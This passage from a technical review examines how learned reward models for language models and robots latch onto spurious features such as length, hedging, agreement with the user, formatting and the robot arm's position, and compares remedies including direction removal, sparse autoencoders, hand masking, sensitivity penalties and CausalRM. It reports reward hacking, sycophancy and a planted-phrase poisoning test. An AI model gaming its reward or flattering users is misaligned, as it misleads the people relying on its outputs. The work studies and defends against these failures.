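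They took the last layer's activations h at the final token of each answer. For length, they averaged these over long correct solutions (h⁺) and over concise correct solutions (h⁻) to the same questions. The difference between the averages, scaled to length 1, is called a difference-of-means probe:

$$p = \frac{\bar h^{+} - \bar h^{-}}{\lVert \bar h^{+} - \bar h^{-} \rVert}$$

They then subtracted the part of each answer's activations that lies along p:

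$$h_{\text{null}} = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p$$

Setting α = 1 removes the whole component of the activations h along p. For example, if p = (1, 0), the activations (3, 4) become (0, 4). If the score is a weighted sum w·h, the edit lowers it by (p·h)(w·p), so removing a direction orthogonal to the weights w changes nothing. The edit therefore tests whether the reward uses the information, while a probe only shows that the information is present.

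The table shows the effect on length. The gap is accuracy on long correct solutions minus accuracy on concise ones, in percentage points. The last two columns come from a separate test, for which new probes were built. In that test, each model picked the best of 64 answers to new maths questions.

| Reward model | Gap before | Gap after | Best of 64 correct, before | Best of 64 correct, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
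| DeBERTa | +34.2 | +0.8 | 32.8% | 36.4% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | −11.8 | −3.0 | 65.8% | 65.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | −13.9 | −3.1 | 71.9% | 71.9% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −25.0 | −6.4 | 71.5% | 71.3% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | −7.5 | −5.5 | 68.3% | 68.5% |

The same procedure reduced a preference for long solutions in one model and a penalty on them in the others, which is good evidence that the direction is related to length. It barely changed which answers the four newer models picked. DeBERTa improved, but its scores still didn't separate right solutions from wrong ones of similar length.

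Hedging gave a similar result. The penalty for hedging a correct answer averaged 22.6 points before the edit and was between −3.6 and 1.8 points afterwards. But the edit also weakened a partly reasonable preference for direct answers. On maths questions that the newer models could answer, they preferred the direct version of the correct answer almost every time before the edit, but only 60% to 74% of the time afterwards.

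The strength of the edit, α, also needs tuning. When the researchers attached the labels "low", "medium" and "high" confidence to answers, full removal raised the correlation between Skywork-Qwen-8B's preferred label and its correctness from 0.18 to 0.39, but setting α to 1.5 reduced it to 0.01. For Skywork-Llama-8B, full removal reduced the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13.

Fein and colleagues also count position bias, a preference for the option listed in a certain place, among the successes. On maths questions, the standard deviation of DeBERTa's accuracy across the four places fell from 27.7 to 4.3 points, but Skywork-Llama-8B's stayed at about 7.6.

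### Agreement and style

Removing the direction for agreement with the user did not work. On maths questions, the edit raised the rate at which AllenAI-Llama-8B followed the user's wrong suggestion from 75.6% to 88.7%. When the model had been wrong and the user was right, it followed the user 27.6% of the time, down from 96.3%. On a set of reasoning tasks, Skywork-Qwen-8B's faulty agreement fell from 36.5% to 16.0%, but its helpful agreement also fell, from 57.0% to 16.8%.

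The researchers also trained a linear classifier on the activations alone to distinguish agreement with a wrong user from agreement with a right one. It scored between 0.49 and 0.77, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while the equivalent classifiers for length scored between 0.84 and 1.00. This suggests that both kinds of agreement lie along roughly the same direction, which would explain why removing it weakens both.

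Fein and colleagues place sensitivity to the writing style of particular language models in the same difficult class, but with less evidence. They don't report trying to correct the reward scores by removing a style direction. Their classifiers for style scored 0.66 to 0.85 before they removed one direction and 0.53 to 0.62 afterwards, a fall towards chance much like the one for length. They may well be right that a simple edit wouldn't be enough, since a linear test can't detect any non-linear traces of style that remain, but their figures don't establish this.

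### Sparse autoencoders

A direction built from averages can mix several features. A sparse autoencoder is a network meant to separate them. It rewrites a list of activations as a much longer list in which only a few entries are non-zero, then rebuilds the original from those few. Many of the entries correspond to something a person can recognise.

In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) used existing sparse autoencoders to look for a preference for formatting. They had a language model write 500 answers with headings, bold type and lists, then produce plain copies with only the formatting symbols removed. For each autoencoder feature, they measured how much more active it was on the formatted version and how consistent that difference was across pairs. They set the ten features that scored highest on these measures to zero and rebuilt the activations. One of the features they examined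 responds to the asterisks that mark bold text.

They tested six reward models on a benchmark with three kinds of comparison. The wrong answer has the better formatting in the hard comparisons, the right answer does in the easy ones, and both answers have the same formatting in the normal ones. Averaged over the six models, accuracy changed as follows.

| Comparisons | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
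| Easy | 88.1% | 83.0% |
| Normal | 74.2% | 73.1% |
| Hard | 46.2% | 53.5% |

One would expect a fall on the easy comparisons if formatting had been helping the models there. Sun and colleagues write that the edit "eliminates format-based differences", but it only narrows the gap between easy and hard comparisons from 41.9 points to 29.5. Either the ten entries miss much of the formatting, or the answers also differ in some other aspect of style.

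Sun and colleagues also conclude that the features must be separated first, because subtracting the average difference between formatted and plain activations lowered overall accuracy to between 48% and 60%. That conclusion seems too strong, since Fein and colleagues got a difference of averages to work using a different edit. Sun and colleagues subtracted a fixed amount from every answer at several layers, whether or not the answer had any formatting, while Fein and colleagues removed only as much as each answer contained, at the last layer.

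The method may suit formatting better than other agent features. The sparse autoencoders came from the language model underlying the reward models, and they rebuilt the reward models' activations well only in the first ten layers. Formatting consists of literal symbols, and most of the relevant entries were in layers 1 to 3. Whether an agent's claim of success matches its actions is more abstract, and I expect a network to represent it later, if at all. Sun and colleagues did succeed with politeness, though. Adding polite phrases to worse answers lowered one model's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%, and the edit raised it to 66.0%.

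Other projects use sparse autoencoders differently. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds one into the reward model, so each score can be traced to a small number of readable features. *SAFER* (2025) looks for features related to safety and tests them by using them to corrupt or clean the training data. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (2025) trains an autoencoder for each layer of a reward model and picks the features whose activity differs between reward hacking and normal reasoning.

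Comparing naturally occurring groups is riskier than comparing matched pairs. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) studies a language model's activations on 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward solutions, but the high-reward solutions were also longer. A feature that separates such groups may track only length.

Fein and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Christian and others that ranks single tokens by the reward they receive. Such a ranking could show that the reward favors certain words. But a single token can't be a correct or incorrect solution, so we can learn little from the ranking about how the reward weighs style against substance.

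### An order of tests for a drawer-opening reward

Suppose a reward learned from video sometimes gives high scores to a robot that is meant to open a drawer, even though the drawer is still shut. The easiest tests should come first, because they may show what the reward is responding to or at least narrow down the possibilities.

1. Score the recordings that already exist, including every failure, and compare the scores with the drawer's measured opening. If shut drawers score low after all, the problem is probably in the policy's training.
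2. Blur the gripper in a few dozen frames, then the drawer front, and rescore. If only the gripper matters, that is a reason to suspect the arm, but no more than a reason.
3. Film matched pairs. Have the robot replay one recorded pulling motion that passes just above the handle without touching it. In one take the drawer stays shut, and in the other a rod through the back of the cabinet pushes it open. Then film the drawer opening and staying shut while the arm is parked. These four videos give both halves of the two-way test, with the cabinet, camera and lighting unchanged. Repeat them with several motions, since one set could be a fluke.
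4. If the arm turns out to matter more than the drawer, show the same videos to the people who labelled the training data. If they make the same mistake, they need a better view of the drawer.
5. If the labellers get it right, look inside the model. Average its activations over videos with and without the arm's motion, with the drawer in the same state, remove the resulting direction and rescore the videos. If the score now follows the drawer, the model had the information and underused it. If the score follows nothing, the cause could be a model that never registered the drawer, or an edit that removed the drawer along with the arm.
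6. Train a policy briefly, even if the reward has passed everything so far. Check which inputs the policy has pushed beyond their range in the training data, and film new matched pairs from its behaviour. In a simulator, where the drawer's true position is available, compute the EPIC distance on the policy's states as well as on the training data.

If there were time for only one test, I would keep the third, because it changes the drawer and the arm separately and needs no access to the model's internals. The sixth is the easiest to skip but probably shouldn't be skipped, since a learned reward can pass every test on familiar videos and still give a high score to a motion that nobody thought to film.

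## Attempts to make the reward ignore the agent

Once tests show that a reward follows the agent, engineers can hide the agent from the reward model, penalise the model for responding to the agent, or change what the model learns from. All of these have worked to some extent in experiments, but usually something was lost or part of the problem remained.

### Painting the hand out of kitchen videos

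Videos of people doing housework are plentiful, but a reward learned from them may depend on how a human hand looks, and a robot doesn't have one. *Look Ma, No Hands! Agent-Environment Factorization of Egocentric Videos* (Chang, Prakash and Gupta, 2023) splits each frame into a picture of the agent and a picture of everything else. Software finds the hand and cuts it out, and an image-generating model fills the gap, partly by using three earlier frames in which the hidden area may have been visible.

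Researchers trained reward models on about 1,000 clips of people opening drawers, cupboards and fridges, with labels derived from elapsed time. They then filmed 25 runs in which a hand-held mechanical grabber stood in for a robot, and measured the rank correlation between the predicted rewards and frame order.

| Images given to the reward model | Drawer | Cupboard | Fridge | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
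| Raw | 0.507 | 0.507 | 0.660 | 0.558 |
| Hand or grabber painted out | 0.574 | 0.570 | 0.671 | 0.605 |
| Painted out, with a dot to mark its position | 0.585 | 0.582 | 0.676 | 0.614 |

The green dot marks the highest point of the hand or grabber in the picture, so it preserves the agent's location but discards its colour and shape. The results suggest that the agent's appearance was a hindrance, while its location was somewhat useful. That makes sense for a drawer, which can't move until a hand reaches it. A reward based only on the drawer stays constant during the approach, but the dot lets the reward rise as the hand gets closer.

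The evidence for the dot is much weaker than for painting out the hand. The dot raised the overall score by only 0.009, which could be chance with 25 recordings, although the gain appeared in all three tasks. A reward can also pass a frame-order test by following the arm alone, so the dot might raise the score by restoring the arm's location, without improving the reward.

A second experiment avoided this problem by counting opened drawers. A real robot chose how far to extend its arm before closing its gripper and pulling back. Over repeated rounds of 20 trials, the reward with the dot led to more successes than the rewards from raw or painted-out images. But the robot chose only that one distance, so it had little opportunity to find strange behaviour that the reward overvalued. Painting out also took 13.6 seconds per image, too slow for a robot that needs rewards in real time.

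Blacking out the agent is faster but leaves its outline visible. In *SHADOW*, Lepert, Doshi and Bohg (2025) show how much an outline can matter, though for policies, not rewards. They trained a policy on a stacking task with one simulated robot arm, blacked out in every image. The policy succeeded 94% of the time with that arm but only 2% and 0% of the time with two other blacked-out arms. They then overlaid the outline of the second arm in the same hand position, so that training and test images contained the same combined shape. Success with both new arms rose to 97%. The method needs a calibrated camera and a geometric model of each robot.

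### Human videos without masking

Sufficiently varied training data can make masking unnecessary. In *Learning Reward Functions for Robotic Manipulation by Observing Humans*, Alakuijala, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues (2022) trained a model called HOLD on 220,847 short clips of people handling objects, with varied hands, backgrounds and camera positions. One version estimates how long a person would take to get from the current image to a goal image. Another measures the distance between encodings of the two images, and is trained to give similar encodings to frames close in time. In both versions, the reward is higher when the estimated time or distance is smaller.

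The learned distances transferred to simulated robot arms that were not in the model's training data. Alakuijala and colleagues used the distances as a penalty alongside a bonus of 1 for completing the task, and scaled them so that the penalty at the start was about a third of the bonus. With the bonus alone, an agent needed ten times as many samples to match the combined reward's performance at pushing a puck, and more than 18 times as many for opening a drawer.

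Without the bonus, the pushing policy quickly learned to match the arm's position in the goal picture and ignored the puck. The researchers' explanation is that the parts of a scene an agent controls directly are highly predictive of elapsed time. The model had handled the change from human hands to robot arms, yet its reward still followed the arm's position, so a reward that ignores the agent's appearance can still track the agent.

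The drawer task had the same problem until the researchers added an intermediate goal picture with the gripper at the handle. With it, the time-estimating version of HOLD without the bonus did about as well as the bonus alone, probably because once the gripper holds the handle, moving the arm to its final position also opens the drawer. A reward that follows the arm then gives the right result, but a designer can't always arrange a task this way.

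The bonus is a more general solution, but it requires a way to detect success, which in these experiments came from the simulator's knowledge of where the object was. When a learned reward is combined with the bonus, the bonus defines the task and the learned reward speeds up exploration.

### Penalising sensitivity to irrelevant inputs

When a reward model's inputs are measurements instead of images, someone can list the ones it should ignore. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) uses a language model to write this list. In its task, a robot arm carries a mug of coffee past a table, a laptop and a person. The reward model's input is 19 numbers that describe the robot's hand and the positions of the other objects and the person. Given an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop", GPT-4o marks each number as relevant (m = 1) or irrelevant (m = 0).

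Training then adds random noise to one irrelevant number at a time and penalises any change in the reward:

$$L_{\text{mask}} = \mathbb{E}\sum_{s}\sum_{j}(1-m_j)\,\big|\,r(s^{(j)})-r(s)\,\big|$$

Here, s is a state from a demonstration, and s⁽ʲ⁾ is the same state with noise added to its j-th number. Training minimises the usual error in explaining the demonstrations plus this penalty multiplied by a weight λ.

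In the two-feature example, any weights with 3w_b + w_o = 2 fit the raters' preferences equally well, but the penalty can distinguish between them. If the list marks the arm's travel as irrelevant and the noise averages 0.5, the penalty is 0.5 × |w_b|, which is 0.3 for the weights that gradient descent found and 0 for the true reward. Training therefore favours the true reward even with a small λ.

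Deleting the irrelevant inputs would be simpler, but training then couldn't correct a mistake in the list. If the list wrongly marked the puck as irrelevant, a model without the puck inputs would have to put all the weight on the arm, regardless of the data. With the penalty, the model would also rely on the arm if the data couldn't separate the two. But if the data included near misses, ignoring the puck would cause errors in predicting the preferences, and with a moderate λ, reducing those errors would outweigh the penalty.

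The penalty did better in experiments. Hwang and colleagues measured how often each learned reward picked the better of two new trajectories. Their method did up to 15% better than a reward model that received the instruction without a list. To perform comparably, that model needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations on average, and a model with deleted inputs needed up to 33% more. Deletion worked reasonably well with perfect lists but poorly with GPT-4o's.

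Hwang and colleagues suggest that deletion did worse because GPT-4o's lists left out numbers that mattered. Their figures only partly support this. On clear instructions about a single object, GPT-4o kept every relevant number, though 21% of the numbers it kept were irrelevant. The main experiment also included preferences about up to five features at once, and the lists may have been worse for those.

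Vague instructions produced less accurate lists. For an instruction like "Stay away", GPT-5 compared the person's demonstration with the shortest path and inferred what the person was avoiding. It recovered the intended instruction 76.4% of the time, which improved the lists, but they were still less accurate than those from clear instructions.

The researchers also tested the rewards on 1,200 demonstrations that two experts gave by guiding a real arm. They used each reward to pick the best of a set of recorded trajectories, then measured how much less true reward that pick had than the best possible choice. This shortfall was 44.8% lower with GPT-4o's lists than without a list, and 59.4% lower with perfect lists. But choosing among recordings is a weak test of a reward, because the set contains no behavior as strange as a spinning arm.

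The task also doesn't test the hardest case for a reward that tracks the agent. Most of the preferences were about the hand's distance from something, so the hand's position was nearly always relevant and the list rarely marked it as something to ignore. The results show that the penalty can make a reward ignore a laptop, but they are weaker evidence that it could make a reward ignore an arm whose position closely follows the puck's.

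### Splitting a language reward model's activations

Nobody can list every irrelevant feature of a text, so some researchers train the reward model to find them. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, from January 2026, introduces CausalRM, which splits the model's activations into two parts and computes the reward from only one. A penalty limits how much information that part can hold. A decoder must rebuild the original activations from both parts, so whatever the scoring part drops has to go into the other. A second network is trained to predict the raters' choices from the part not used for the reward, and training adjusts the split to make those predictions inaccurate.

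The paper compares CausalRM with a standard reward model and two earlier alternatives, InfoRM and GoalRM. InfoRM also limits how much information reaches the score, while GoalRM trains the activations to separate good answers from bad ones. The figures are percentages from test questions similar to the training data.

| Test | Standard | InfoRM | GoalRM | CausalRM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
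| Picking the better maths solution | 67.9 | 66.1 | 68.3 | 70.1 |
| Maths answers correct after RLHF | 67.8 | 48.0 | 72.5 | 74.0 |
| Picking the better dialogue answer | 70.6 | 70.8 | 71.1 | 72.3 |
| The same, with a planted phrase | 59.2 | 66.8 | 62.2 | 70.6 |

Before RLHF, the maths model answered 66.9% of the questions correctly. CausalRM's gain over that figure is good evidence of a better policy because a program can check maths answers. However, the standard reward model was better than CausalRM at ranking solutions to the harder competition problems (60.2% against 58.4%).

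For the last row, the researchers added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 80% of the preferred answers in the training data and 20% of the rejected ones. When only one answer in a pair had the phrase, that answer was the preferred one about 94% of the time. In the test, the phrase appeared in 30% of answers regardless of quality. The standard model lost 11.4 points and CausalRM lost 1.7.

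The paper calls this a test of sycophantic bias, but a stock opening is different from agreement with a mistaken user. It is unclear why the method worked. The training objective cannot directly distinguish a real cause of preference from something that merely predicts it. The planted phrase predicted the raters' choices very well, so the objective should have pushed it into the scoring part. The limit on information may explain some of the resistance, since InfoRM has a similar limit and lost only 4.0 points.

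InfoRM was less affected by the planted phrase than the standard model and GoalRM were, but the maths policy trained on it was by far the worst. The two tests used different tasks, so they don't show that one result caused the other. Still, a reward model can pass a test for one known cue and have another flaw that ruins the policy trained on it.

### Rewards made of separate, adjustable items

Another approach builds the reward from parts that a person can read. *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) turned Anthropic's published principles for its model Claude into 329 items, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback. A language model scores an answer on each item, and the reward is a weighted sum of the scores. The researchers used 89 of the items in their experiments and estimated the starting weights from language models' rankings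 of answers.

The sycophancy item includes a matched-pair test. The grader compares an answer with new answers to the same request with the user's opinion removed, and scores how much the substance changed. An answer that agrees with the user gets no penalty if the model would have given the same judgment without seeing that opinion.

Because the reward's weights were readable, the researchers could find a fault in Gemma, one of the three language models tested. The weights estimated from its rankings rewarded sycophancy, even though Gemma had received principles that discourage it. The researchers then penalised sycophancy, used the new reward to select answers, and trained all three models on those answers. To measure the effect, they asked each model to rate the same text after the user had claimed to like it or dislike it. The gap between the ratings shrank substantially in all three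 models, including on kinds of text excluded from training. Some gap remained, partly because the grader sometimes gave a more sycophantic answer a lower sycophancy score.

To prevent such faults, the researchers also constrained the signs of the weights during fitting, so that desirable behaviour could never lower the reward and undesirable behaviour could never raise it. In the puck example, requiring w_b to be zero or negative would exclude all three faulty rewards in the table. But the designer has to know the right sign, and the constraint has no effect on features outside the list.

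Another experiment suggests that the choice of items can matter more than the constraints. The researchers altered preference labels so that job recommendations matching gender stereotypes won more often. Policies trained on ordinary reward models picked up the bias, while those trained on the itemised rewards changed little as the bias increased, with or without sign constraints. The items could record that an answer treated men and women differently, but not which of them it favoured, so the reward had little way to learn the stereotype. Similarly, for the simulated reaching arm, removing irrelevant inputs from the reward model drastically improved the policy.

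Changing one weight sometimes affected other behaviour. A higher weight on helpfulness produced more helpful answers but also more harmful ones, and shifted some models' answers in a liberal direction. Scores on general tests of knowledge and instruction-following stayed broadly stable, although some trained models did worse than the originals.

### When one bias replaces another

Most of these remedies target a known feature. Lamparth and colleagues argue that removing one such feature from a reward can shift optimisation pressure to correlated features, which the policy can still exploit. They call this reward bias substitution.

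Their main experiment trained a small Llama model against an open reward model, with a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens of answer. Each setting had four runs. The table compares the runs with no penalty to those with the 8-point penalty.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
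| Correct answers to open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change, so a developer who checked only that and length would have called the penalty a success. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at their original levels, which is strong evidence that the penalty caused the damage.

The evidence for the proposed mechanism is weaker. Hedges add words, so a length penalty could remove them directly, even if the reward model had no preference for confidence. A run with the same penalty and a learned reward that scored every answer equally would help separate the two explanations. The strongest penalty was also severe. Cutting 34 tokens reduced it by 2.7 points, and under the Bradley-Terry formula a lead of that size means raters would prefer the higher-scoring answer about 94% of the time.

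In 14,375 answers from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault, those that endorsed the person's behaviour were on average 124.5 characters shorter than the others. A length penalty might therefore be expected to make models substitute sycophancy for length, but the penalised models showed no significant change in sycophancy.

### Why ordinary tests can't detect the exchange

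Lamparth and colleagues also proved that tests on a fixed set of answers can't always distinguish a successful repair from a harmful one. In their proof, an answer has three features, which can stand for length, confidence and quality. The true reward is quality. The learned reward is the sum of all three, and the repair removes length.

Removing the reward for length makes answers shorter. It also reduces any feature that correlates with length in the original model's answers, and increases any feature that correlates with brevity. The table gives four cases, with optimisation strength set to 1.

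| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | The paper's label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Every row has the same reward, repair and test set, and only the language model that the reward will train differs. The test scores are therefore the same in every row, even if the testers know the true quality of each answer. This situation arises when a developer buys or downloads a repaired reward model, because its published test scores came from other models' answers.

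The definition of "substitution" is broader than the name suggests, because it counts any change in another spurious feature, whether up or down. In the third row, confidence falls, so the repair has reduced both biases, and the harm comes from losing some quality along with the length. If the correlation between length and confidence were −0.5, confidence would rise by 0.5 and the name would fit. The proof holds in both cases, but a result that meets the definition doesn't always show that a new bias has replaced the old one.

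The proof also depends on the test answers differing from those of the model being trained. If they come from that model, a developer can estimate the effect in advance by giving more weight to the answers that training would make more common. Lamparth and colleagues note that this estimate becomes unreliable when training leads to answers that the original model rarely gives.

They found a similar gap in a published method that adjusts reward scores for length after training. Over a mixed set of prompts, the method cut the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across five reward models. But a policy learns from differences between answers to the same prompt. When the researchers compared such answers after the adjustment, the four newer reward models favoured shorter ones, three of them by more than their original length preference. When they used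 the adjusted rewards to choose among answers, quality fell in some cases and rose in others.

### Checking the trained policy

Lamparth and colleagues propose testing a repaired reward by how it affects a policy's behavior. A developer would briefly train a policy against it, or use it to pick the highest-scoring of many answers, and then measure true quality along with at least length, confidence and sycophancy. They recommend repeating this with two unrelated language models, because the same repair can help one and harm another. They also advise trying the repair at partial strength. If a weaker version improves quality, the original repair was probably too strong. If no weaker version does, the repair has probably removed something useful.

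The paper surveyed 30 published repairs and found that none came with all the evidence this requires. For twelve of them, the studies measured an improvement in trained or selected answers but didn't track enough other features. Even a full set of measurements would support only what the paper calls "no substitution within the measured panel", since an untracked feature could still have changed.

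Gaebler and colleagues offer a partial reply, but not an independent one, because Lamparth co-wrote both papers. When the reward included many behaviours, adjusting the weight on political arguments changed the targeted behaviour and left harmfulness fairly stable. A long list may therefore reduce substitution by leaving fewer features free to change. But the researchers trained on answers they chose from fixed sets, which gives a policy less scope to exploit the reward than reinforcement learning does. They acknowledge that behaviour missing from the list could become a new proxy, and that stronger optimisation might cause reward hacking.

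The objection also applies to robots, because a reward that ignores the arm's pixels can create a new incentive to hide a misplaced puck behind the arm.

### What each remedy requires

The remedies differ most in what an engineer must already have.

| Requirement | Remedies | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A body that software can find in the image | Painting out the hand, object-only rewards | The arm can still hide the object |
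| A list of irrelevant or undesirable features | Sensitivity penalties, length penalties, itemised rewards, direction removal | Features missing from the list |
| Data that separate the agent from the outcome | Videos of failures | Failures the data don't include |
| An outcome that a program can check | Success bonuses, final-state checks | Tasks with no clear correct result |

Robots usually meet the first requirement but written answers don't, so language researchers rely more on lists. How well a list works depends on how well someone has guessed what a policy will exploit. The constraining sets used with discriminators don't require a list, but they can't remove a bias towards where the arm ends up. CausalRM doesn't require a list either, but it learns its split from the same preference data that contain the spurious features.

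A checkable outcome is the most useful of the four, because it helps even when it doesn't supply the reward. Lamparth and colleagues needed trivia questions with known answers to show that their length penalty did harm. A developer who can't check every outcome may still be able to check a few hundred, by measuring how far the drawer opened or looking up whether the refund exists. That may be too few to train on, but it can be enough to detect a large drop in true performance after a repair.
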